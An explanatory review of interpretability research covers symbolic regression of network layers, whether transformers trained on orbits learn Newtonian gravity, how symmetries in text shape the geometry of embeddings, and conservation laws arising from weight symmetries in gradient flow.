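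On the later part of the trajectory used for training, the formulas had a mean squared error of 15.7, compared with 8.2 for the neural network. But they were substantially more accurate than the network on average over 200 new trajectories. The formulas are not exactly the Lorenz equations under a linear change of coordinates, because two of SymTorch's three formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates can't create products of three.

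### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues also applied SymTorch to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes 1,536 activations, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them back to 1,536. Symbolic regression can't handle so many variables, so they used principal component analysis to reduce the MLP's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8. SymTorch then fitted eight formulas in 32 variables.

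They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely words or word parts. They started with the MLPs whose replacement did the least harm, and compared the formulas with two controls. One control kept the original MLPs but compressed their inputs and outputs in the same way, and the other skipped the MLPs.

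| MLPs changed | Increase with formulas | Increase with compression only | Increase with MLPs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |

When up to three layers were replaced, the formulas did almost exactly as much damage as compressing the inputs and outputs of the original MLPs. When more layers were replaced, the formulas did less damage than compression. Tan and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is reducing to a few dimensions, not fitting the formulas. This holds for the layers they replaced, but not for the model's second layer, where compression raised the perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

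The formulas captured little of what the MLPs contribute, judging by a control that skips the MLPs. Skipping one MLP worsened performance by 0.57 and replacing it with formulas worsened it by 0.44, so the formulas recovered only about a fifth of that MLP's contribution. For seven layers, they recovered about a third.

The experiment aimed to speed up the model. Replacing between one and seven MLPs made it 2–19% faster and reduced its memory use by up to 18.7%. Tan and colleagues say that all seven versions lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. By their own figures, however, Llama-3.2-1B was faster than the versions with five or more replaced layers and had equal or lower perplexity.

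The results are only weak evidence about whether language models contain quantities with short formulas. Principal components are the directions of greatest variation, and a meaningful quantity may not lie along any of them or may vary too little to be included. The graph networks succeeded because their design assigned the interaction between two particles to one component. An ordinary language model's design doesn't separate functions in a comparable way, so it doesn't show which part a researcher should fit with a formula.

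### Formulas that fit for the wrong reason

A search can return only formulas that its operators can express. SymTorch's default operators are addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials. AI Feynman failed on two of the harder equations. One would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe to solve by brute force, but Udrescu and Tegmark say that different units and a symbol for squaring would have made it quick.

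A formula with the wrong operator can also closely match the right one. In Patel and Wetzel's experiment with the potential ½x² + ¼x⁴, one candidate used exp(x²), which is approximately 1 + x² + x⁴/2 when x is small. Apart from the constant 1, which doesn't affect gradients, this is twice the potential energy. The two formulas differ greatly at large x, so only data from a wider range can distinguish them.

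Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave to arithmetic questions. For addition, multiplication and conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but a more complicated one had a better PySR score. For multiplication, the more complicated formula was x₁x₀ plus a correction containing the sine of x₀. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is mostly right but makes systematic errors. The sine term is not evidence that the model computes a sine, because sine was among the few functions available to describe the errors. The search used only the questions and answers, not the model's activations.

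Wetzel built a test in which a formula fits the data but doesn't describe the network. The data had two classes, with x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ both greater than 1 in one class and both less than 1 in the other. Either product is enough to separate the classes, and symbolic regression on the data found x₁x₂. Wetzel then trained a neural network on the same data and searched for a formula that matched its gradients, which gave x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The network's output correlated strongly with this sum and only weakly with either product alone.

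Matching gradients therefore described the network better than fitting its task did. But the formula describes only how a unit's value depends on the input. Different internal calculations can produce the same dependence, and when the unit is in a hidden layer, the formula doesn't show whether later layers use its value.

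## Whether a good predictor of orbits contains the law of gravitation

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict orbits very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did also learns Newton's law, and concluded that theirs had not. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the network's design.

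### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets subject only to the star's gravity. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the sun). The bins served as tokens, the discrete symbols that language models use. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million weights.

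The network's predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position at one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network learns a new task from a few examples. Infinitely many functions fit a small dataset, so any learner must favour some over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. A learner that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine the future motion. For a planet and its star in a plane, these quantities are six numbers.

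Despite its name, the inductive bias probe does not read activations. It works as follows:

1. Create 100 small datasets. Each contains 100 orbits, labelled with a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state. The weights come from 50 random draws, of which the experimenter keeps the one that best preserves the distances between states.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it further until it outputs these labels.
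3. Run all the copies on the same new orbits and measure how far apart their predictions are for each pair of orbits.
4. Repeat this with an "oracle", a simple model that learns from the same labels but receives the true state.
5. Sort the pairs into 20 groups by the distance between the oracle's predictions, and plot the network's average distance in each group against it.

The points would lie on a 45-degree line if the network extrapolated as the oracle does, but they did not. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version, with only two bodies of comparable mass per system and two labels from every test orbit, but the result was still poor.

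### Five formulas for one network

Next, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the sun's eight planets, but it predicted the force poorly at the remaining points. An oracle with the true state predicted the force at those points well.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and used PySR to fit formulas to its predictions. They did this for five samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies.

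| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. The same search returned Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions, so the search settings did not cause the failure.

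Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, and PySR returns its best short formula even when no short formula fits well. The disagreement among the five formulas is therefore good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law in these variables, but not that the network switches between five laws.

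The oracle also had an advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit, so the mass had almost no effect on the recorded positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by giving the network two force values from each test system, which is enough in principle to work out the constant in front of 1/r². The two-body systems are a fairer test because both bodies move visibly, and their distances from the centre of mass give the ratio of their masses. The formula there, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was also wrong.

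*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) also reports a smaller test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text included Newton's laws. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of those positions, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. An earlier version of the paper lists the fitted formulas, which were F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

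None of these formulas contains the distance, but the five systems were a weak test of dependence on distance. The force was about 15 times as strong in one system as in the weakest, while within three of the systems it varied by only about 10% or less. A formula could therefore fit reasonably well by using mass to distinguish the systems. The test also doesn't show what a model would do if the numbers were identified as forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

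### Bins, noise and context length

Liu and colleagues first trace the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, it broke up into four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot work out distances, let alone forces.

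To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the part of the coordinate that the probe could not explain was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, the map improved much more slowly at large amounts of data.

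The 0.86 figure describes only the embeddings, the network's first step. Later layers could still recover accurate positions, and the network's predictions would be hard to explain if they didn't. The poor map may have made forces difficult to learn from a few examples, but it doesn't show that the network had no access to distances.

Continuous coordinates remove the need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that with continuous coordinates, small errors build up as the network predicts from its own output, often sending the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate predictions than the best choice of bins at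 every amount of data.

Good predictions still did not produce a precise representation of the force. That depended on the context length, the number of past positions available to the network. In Newtonian mechanics, two positions a short time Δt apart are enough to calculate the next one:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration, which is the force per unit mass, points towards the sun and has size GM/r², where M is the sun's mass. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit with r = 1 and GM = 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier, its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives (2, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) − (0.04, 0) = (0.980, 0.199) for the next position, which is correct to three decimal places. Kepler's approach would instead fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue along it.

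Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity. For each quantity, they report the highest R² across layers.

| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (strength and components) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. Between these extremes, longer contexts made the networks steadily more Keplerian and improved their orbit predictions.

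All four figures are high, so each network encodes both descriptions to some extent, but the variance left unexplained for the force is 0.1% with the short context and 10% with the long one. Both descriptions were also easy to obtain from the input. GM was 1 for every orbit, so the force per unit mass depended only on the current position, and two successive positions were enough to determine the whole ellipse. A network restricted to two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing something close to the acceleration, so the restriction itself partly explains why that network encodes the force.

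It would not carry over directly to the original experiment. The stars' masses there varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions to infer the star's pull. When positions are recorded every six months, a planet 0.3 astronomical units from a sun-like star completes about three orbits between them, so the formula above would be useless.

### No stable variables, or different ones

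In a blog post about the reply, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several world models can do equally well when a network has only one task, and that the transformer had learned Kepler's model. The second claim goes beyond the evidence if it refers to the network that Vafa and colleagues trained. Liu and colleagues examined only that network's embeddings, and found the ellipse parameters in their own networks that used continuous coordinates.

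The explanation is plausible, though. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time without calculating any force. A Keplerian network could also explain half of the probe's result. A planet has very different positions and velocities at opposite ends of its ellipse, but a network organised around ellipses might make similar predictions for both because the ellipse is the same. The other half is harder to explain this way, because two planets with nearly the same position and velocity around the same star also have nearly the same ellipse.

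Vafa and colleagues used the inductive bias probe to test alternatives like this for the board game Othello. They fine-tuned a network trained to predict moves so that it would reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the true one. They then measured how often a transformer's predictions on new tasks differed between two different boards. The score was 0.625 when the boards had different legal moves and 0.458 when they had the same legal moves. The transformer therefore seems to have relied partly on the set of legal moves, a stable variable that is coarser than the board.

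Failure to recover a law rules out only one proposed set of variables, and the network may still represent others. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an experimenter must specify a world model before testing for it. They didn't test ellipse parameters as an alternative world model for the orbits.

Those parameters would be more than a memorised curve. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two ways of predicting where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws smooth curves through the recorded angles. The other calculates the orbits of Mars and Earth from a few numbers, such as period, eccentricity and orientation, then works out the angles from the orbits.

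### Why an ellipse does not move a planet

An ellipse's parameters are themselves conserved quantities. If a and b are half the long and short axes of the ellipse and GM = 1, a planet's energy E and angular momentum L per unit mass satisfy

E = −1/(2a) and L² = b²/a

The probes also tested for the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun towards the planet's closest approach and gives the third conserved quantity, the orientation of the orbit. The Keplerian network therefore encoded all three conserved quantities of a planar orbit almost perfectly, and a search for conserved quantities in its hidden states should have a good chance of finding them. The same search would reject the force, because its direction changes throughout the orbit. In Newton's account, the rule that relates force to position stays constant, but that rule is not a quantity with a value in the hidden state.

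Training a network to output a conserved quantity can still improve its predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar transformer, also with 7,000 bins, to output each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Its long-range forecasts improved, even though it didn't use the angular momentum output to generate them. But the extra training changed the whole network, so the improvement doesn't show that the forecasts depend on the encoded angular momentum. They also found that outputting a physical quantity more accurately doesn't necessarily improve long-range forecasts.

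A conserved quantity does not cause the motion, as the effect of a push shows. Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 on a circle of radius 1, again with GM = 1. Its energy per unit mass is ½ − 1 = −0.5, so its semi-major axis a is 1. If a forward push raises its speed to 1.2, the energy becomes 0.72 − 1 = −0.28 and a rises to about 1.79. The gravitational force at that point is the same before and after the push. The force, together with the planet's position and new velocity, determines where it goes next, and the larger ellipse is a consequence.

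A network that computes forces could predict the new orbit once it had two positions from after the push, whereas a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test their networks on disturbed orbits. They also did not intervene on either network to check whether it uses the quantities it encodes.

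## How symmetries in data shape the geometry of representations

Symmetries in text can produce recognisable shapes in the representations of networks trained on it, even though text has no law of motion for researchers to look for, as they did with planets. In the best-known example, a language model's activations for the twelve month names lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, when plotted along their two main directions of variation.

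*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to how often the names appear near each other in text. After adjusting for how common each name is, this rate depends mostly on the number of months between the two names, so January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. This is a translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the statistic unchanged.

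### From word counts to a circle

The proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from pairs of nearby words. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ the frequency of word i. The relevant statistic is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The entry of M for two words is 0 if they co-occur as often as chance predicts, and ⅔ if they co-occur twice as often. Training such a model approximately amounts to finding the eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value. A model with d dimensions keeps the coordinates for the d largest eigenvalues.

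The four seasons are a small enough cycle to work out by hand. Suppose M is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the rows of M are

(1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5)
(0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2)
(0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.5)
(0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 1)

Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves:

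| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Wave |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | Constant |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | Cosine, one cycle a year |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | Sine, one cycle a year |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | Cosine, two cycles a year |

For the second eigenvector, the first row of M gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8, and the other rows give 0, −0.8 and 0, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. The sine has the same eigenvalue because shifting every season by one place leaves M unchanged. This symmetry means that shifting an eigenvector gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and shifting the cosine gives the sine.

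Principal component analysis subtracts the average vector, which removes the constant wave. The next two waves place winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), so the four seasons lie on a circle. The last wave adds a third coordinate, 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn. This bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle crisp.

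The circle dominates when association falls with distance, because slow waves then have the largest eigenvalues. Symmetry alone would not produce this. If opposite and neighbouring seasons both had the value 0.2, the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.8 and the seasons would form a regular tetrahedron, with all four equally far apart.

### Months, years and places

With twelve months, the wave with k cycles a year turns by 30k° per month. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls roughly exponentially as the gap between them grows. From this they derive the relative sizes of the circles, with radii proportional to

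1/√(1 + σ²π²k²)

Here σ measures how far the association extends, in units of half a year. Faster waves therefore have smaller circles.

Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve. Its coordinates are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles between the first year and the last. The two slowest waves give the curve its overall bend, and faster waves add ripples. For places, the theory similarly assumes that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them. US states are too irregularly spaced for an exact formula, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically for the 48 contiguous states. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map.

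The theory also explains why a linear probe can read the year of an event or the latitude of a city from a language model's activations. The probe approximates a straight line with a weighted sum of waves, as in a Fourier series, and the approximation improves as it uses more components. A representation can contain a map or timeline simply because nearby places and dates appear together in text.

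### Other groups of transformations

Shifts of the calendar form a group, meaning that combining two of them gives another shift and every shift can be undone. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to other groups. It requires that some transformation in the group carries any given word in a family to any other, and that applying the same transformation to two words never changes their value of M. The words' coordinates are then entries of the group's irreducible representations, which are ways of writing the transformations as matrices that cannot be split into smaller independent blocks. ("Representation" here does not mean a network's activations.) The group determines which entries can appear in the coordinates, and their strengths depend on the text.

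For the calendar, the functions are the sines and cosines already derived. Storan and colleagues' second example is the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. Transposition moves every note by the same interval, and inversion reverses the direction of every interval, which swaps major and minor. The theory predicts that major and minor chords lie on circles of equal radius in the same plane.

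In Bach's chorales, the strongest wave turns by 150° per semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns the wave by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours on the circle, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths. The slowest wave is not the strongest here because the association between chords does not simply fall with the number of semitones between them.

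The third example is the night sky. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them, the coordinates are spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent on a sphere of sines and cosines. They come in sets of 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first set reproduces the stars' positions on the sphere, and later sets vary more rapidly across it.

Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will have no such symmetry. They chose months, chords and stars because their statistics do.

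### From training targets to the final layer

The proofs about word embeddings do not cover language models, because a language model predicts the next token from a whole context. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) proves a related result for a language model's final layer. This layer multiplies the context's vector by an output matrix, which has one row per token, to compute a score for each token.

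Suppose that the words "A project starts on Monday and finishes on" continue with Tuesday in 50% of cases, Wednesday in 30% and Thursday in 20%, and that changing the starting day shifts the percentages by the same number of days. The seven lists of percentages, one for each starting day, then form a circulant matrix. Du and colleagues prove that the best possible matrix of scores is also circulant. The inner products among the seven output rows form a circulant matrix too, as do those among the seven context vectors.

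The proof assumes that the earlier layers can produce any context vectors within a limit on their total size. Finding the best scores is then a convex problem with a single solution. Shifting all the days in that solution gives an equally good one, so the two must be the same.

The other assumptions are also strong. The shifts in the training targets must be exact, and the limits on the size of the output matrix and the context vectors must both bind. The result covers a small set of tokens, such as the weekdays, and requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. It therefore doesn't apply to a full vocabulary, which has around 100,000 tokens, far more than a model has dimensions.

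If the words are fully interchangeable, so that any reordering leaves the set of training targets unchanged, the theorem says that every pair of output rows forms the same angle, as in the tetrahedron above. Weekdays would be interchangeable in this sense if the model only had to name tomorrow, with one correct answer for each day, because reordering the days would leave the set of seven targets unchanged. The best output rows would then be equally far apart instead of forming a circle. The order of the week can appear only if some wrong or alternative days are likelier than others.

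Symmetric data can also constrain the weights. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that, for a class of synthetic tasks, training can stay within a small subspace of the weight space.

### Evidence from word embeddings

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, and the months and years formed the predicted curves. "May" sits off the circle for months because it is also a verb, so they left it out when finding the main directions. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which are discussed so much on Wikipedia that the statistics no longer depend only on the gap between years.

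Storan and colleagues measured the fit by rotating the predicted positions to match the actual ones as closely as possible, then calculating the cosine of the angle between each word's predicted and actual position. A cosine of 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, they repeated this with the words' labels shuffled.

| Family | Text | Mean cosine | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
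| Chords | 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Stars and constellations | Four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |

For the months, the two largest circles turned by a median of 31° and 66° per month, compared with the predicted 30° and 60°. The result for stars is the weakest, and the choice of books favoured it, because Storan and colleagues kept only the four of 24 astronomy books in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with closeness in the sky. The 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no such correlation, partly because many star names there have other meanings. Simulations suggest that the fit could be imperfect because the four books total only 131,000 words.

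To test whether the circle of months depends on how often months co-occur with each other, Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order when the embeddings had 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Embeddings with enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly would have reproduced the zeros as well.

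The information survives in other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a time of year tᵢ around which it is most common. If words depend on each other only through the season, then

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

for some function K. The symmetry then applies to all seasonal words, not just the months. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, while the edit changes only the 144 entries for pairs of months, so its effect becomes negligible in a large vocabulary. In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" took the place of the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order.

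### Evidence from language models

Karkada and colleagues compared the same predictions with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In their plots, the months formed a circle and the years an open curve, as in the word embeddings. "May" fell on the circle when the prompt made clear that it was a month. Other patterns came from how the model divides text into tokens. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar representations. For states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and the researchers left it out. They did not repeat the removal test by retraining a language model, so the robustness result applies only to word embeddings.

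Storan and colleagues found the circle of fifths in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a mean cosine of 0.91 (0.29 for shuffled labels). They also analysed seven large language models' activations for 188 stars and constellations, using data released by Berdnikov and Liokumovich, who had found that the objects lay on a sphere. In Mistral Large 2, the first set of spherical harmonics matched with a mean cosine of 0.92 (0.12 for shuffled objects), and the second set with 0.73 (0.17 for shuffled objects). Five of the seven models had clear harmonic structure, Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and GPT-OSS-120B had little.

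Even in Mistral, the angle between two objects explained only about half of the variation in how similar their activations were (R² = 0.49). For ChordBERT and the large models, Storan and colleagues used similarities between activations in place of text statistics because they did not have the training text. The results therefore show that the activations are approximately symmetric, but they do not show that symmetry in the text caused this.

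Du and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and RWKV7-7.2B, and report that all three approximately match the predicted patterns. For the weekdays, they measured the distance between the matrix of inner products and the nearest circulant matrix. A small distance supports the symmetry but does not show that the weekdays lie on a circle, because seven vectors of equal length with the same angle between every pair also have a circulant matrix of inner products.

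### What a search can gain from this

A researcher who knows the data's symmetry group knows roughly which features to look for. This helps when searching a language model's activations for generators, because that search needs strong restrictions. For the months of the year, moving one month forward should, according to the theory, rotate each of a few planes by 30k°, where k is an integer that can differ between planes. One could fit those rotations to the vectors for the twelve months instead of searching all possible matrices.

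Knowing the group also reduces the data required. When Storan and colleagues averaged the entries of M that the chord symmetry makes equal, they needed only 12 chorales to predict the embeddings of held-out chorales with a mean cosine of 0.892. Without the averaging, they needed about 50.

One can also infer a symmetry group from an observed geometry. Pairs of nearly equal eigenvalues suggest a cycle, and sets of 3, 5 and 7 nearly equal eigenvalues suggest a sphere. But several groups can fit almost equally well. Transposition alone explained 83.0% of the variation in Bach's chord statistics with 26 free parameters, while transposition and inversion together explained 82.2% with 19. Storan and colleagues prefer the second because it explains nearly as much with fewer parameters. Searching for a group this way also requires starting with a list of related words, and for most words it is unclear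 what the list or the group would be.

Finding the geometry does not show that a model computes with it. Factorising a table of word counts produces the same circle of months, even though this procedure never has to answer questions about months. A language model could therefore have the circle only because of the statistics of its training text. Karkada and colleagues cite other work reporting that language models do use such waves for addition, for example to find the month five months after November. Confirming this for a particular model requires an intervention that moves its activations around the circle.

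## Symmetries of the weights and what training conserves

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. In the network f(x) = w₂w₁x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves every output unchanged. A hidden unit with the ReLU activation passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves every output unchanged.

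These symmetries change the weights without changing the function the network computes, whereas those that LieGG and similar methods find change the network's input. Weight symmetries matter because training conserves certain functions of the weights, and because some apparent properties of a representation depend on which of the equivalent weight settings training happens to reach.

### A conserved quantity in a network with two weights

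The loss of the network f(x) = w₂w₁x depends on the weights only through their product. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to that product. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to w₁ is gw₂ and the derivative with respect to w₂ is gw₁, so under gradient flow

dw₁/dt = −gw₂ and dw₂/dt = −gw₁

The difference of the squares therefore changes at the rate

d(w₁² − w₂²)/dt = 2w₁(−gw₂) − 2w₂(−gw₁) = 0

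The value of g depends on the data and the loss, but it cancels, so training conserves w₁² − w₂² on every dataset.

Suppose f(x) = 2x fits the data best. If training starts at w₁ = √3 and w₂ = 0, the conserved value is 3 and the weights end at (2, 1). If both weights start at the same positive value, the conserved value is 0 and they end at (√2, √2).

Real training takes finite steps. A step of size η changes the weights to w₁ − ηgw₂ and w₂ − ηgw₁. When we square these and subtract, the terms in ηgw₁w₂ cancel, leaving

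new difference = (1 − η²g²)(w₁² − w₂²)

With ηg = 0.1, each step removes 1% of the difference. If η is halved, each step removes only a quarter as much, but covering the same distance takes about twice as many steps, so the total drift roughly halves. The law is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

### Counting every law

In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré showed how to count the laws of this kind for a given network design. A function of the weights is conserved on every dataset if its gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which some dataset could push the weights. This is the condition ∇H · f = 0 again, with the weights as the state and many possible velocities instead of one. If there are D weights and r independent directions, there are at most D − r independent laws. The two-weight network can move only along (w₂,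 w₁), so it has 2 − 1 = 1 law.

The true number can be lower than D − r, for the same reason that a car can get into a parking space beside it. The car cannot move sideways, but a driver can combine steering with moving forwards and backwards to shift it sideways. Similarly, alternating between datasets can move the weights in a direction in which no single dataset pushes them. For two directions of motion χ₁ and χ₂, this extra direction is their Lie bracket:

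[χ₁, χ₂] = (change in χ₁ along χ₂) − (change in χ₂ along χ₁)

Any quantity that stays constant along χ₁ and χ₂ must also stay constant along their bracket. Marcotte and colleagues therefore keep adding brackets until no new directions appear, which gives a Lie algebra. If its directions span the same number of dimensions, k, at all nearby weights, there are exactly D − k independent conservation laws in that neighbourhood.

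A network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no activation function shows the difference. It has six weights:

f(x) = (u₁a₁ + u₂a₂)x₁ + (u₁b₁ + u₂b₂)x₂

With the weights in the order (u₁, u₂, a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂), data can push them along two independent directions, one for each input's coefficient:

χ₁ = (a₁, a₂, u₁, u₂, 0, 0) and χ₂ = (b₁, b₂, 0, 0, u₁, u₂)

This suggests 6 − 2 = 4 laws. But the bracket is (0, 0, b₁, b₂, −a₁, −a₂), which is a new direction. Further brackets add nothing, so there are 6 − 3 = 3 laws:

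- u₁² − a₁² − b₁²
- u₂² − a₂² − b₂²
- u₁u₂ − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The first two compare the outgoing and incoming weights of a single hidden unit, and they still hold if the units use ReLU. The third involves both units and doesn't hold with ReLU. Marcotte and colleagues prove that laws of these forms are the only ones for two-layer linear networks and for two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms. For deeper networks, they counted the laws in small examples and found none beyond those already known, but they had no general proof.

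### When a symmetry gives a conservation law

The six-weight network has only three conservation laws, although the continuous symmetries of its weights have four independent generators. An analogy with Noether's theorem would suggest one law for each generator. The symmetries consist of mixing the two hidden units with any invertible 2 × 2 matrix and undoing the mixing in the next layer.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) explains this gap using a slightly larger network with the same two counts. Noether's theorem does not apply directly, because gradient flow does not come from a Lagrangian. The generator of a symmetry and the gradient of a conserved quantity must both be orthogonal to every direction of training. A generator gives a conservation law only if it is also the gradient of some function.

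For the two-weight network, the generator of the rescaling is (w₁, −w₂), the gradient of ½(w₁² − w₂²). In the larger networks, the symmetry without a conservation law is a rotation that mixes the two hidden units. Its generator is not the gradient of any function. Such a function would keep rising as the weights rotated, but it would have to return to its original value after a full turn, when the weights are back where they started.

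Nguyen and Montúfar prove that every conservation law comes from a symmetry of the loss, although that symmetry may hold only over a limited range. The number of symmetries without a matching law equals the number of directions the Lie brackets add, which is one in the six-weight network. Their condition also finds laws that two earlier frameworks modelled on Noether's theorem miss. For example, gradient flow conserves w₂ − w₁² in the network f(x) = w₁ exp(2w₂)x, which computes the same function if w₂ increases by t and w₁ is multiplied by exp(−2t).

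### Transformers and modern activations

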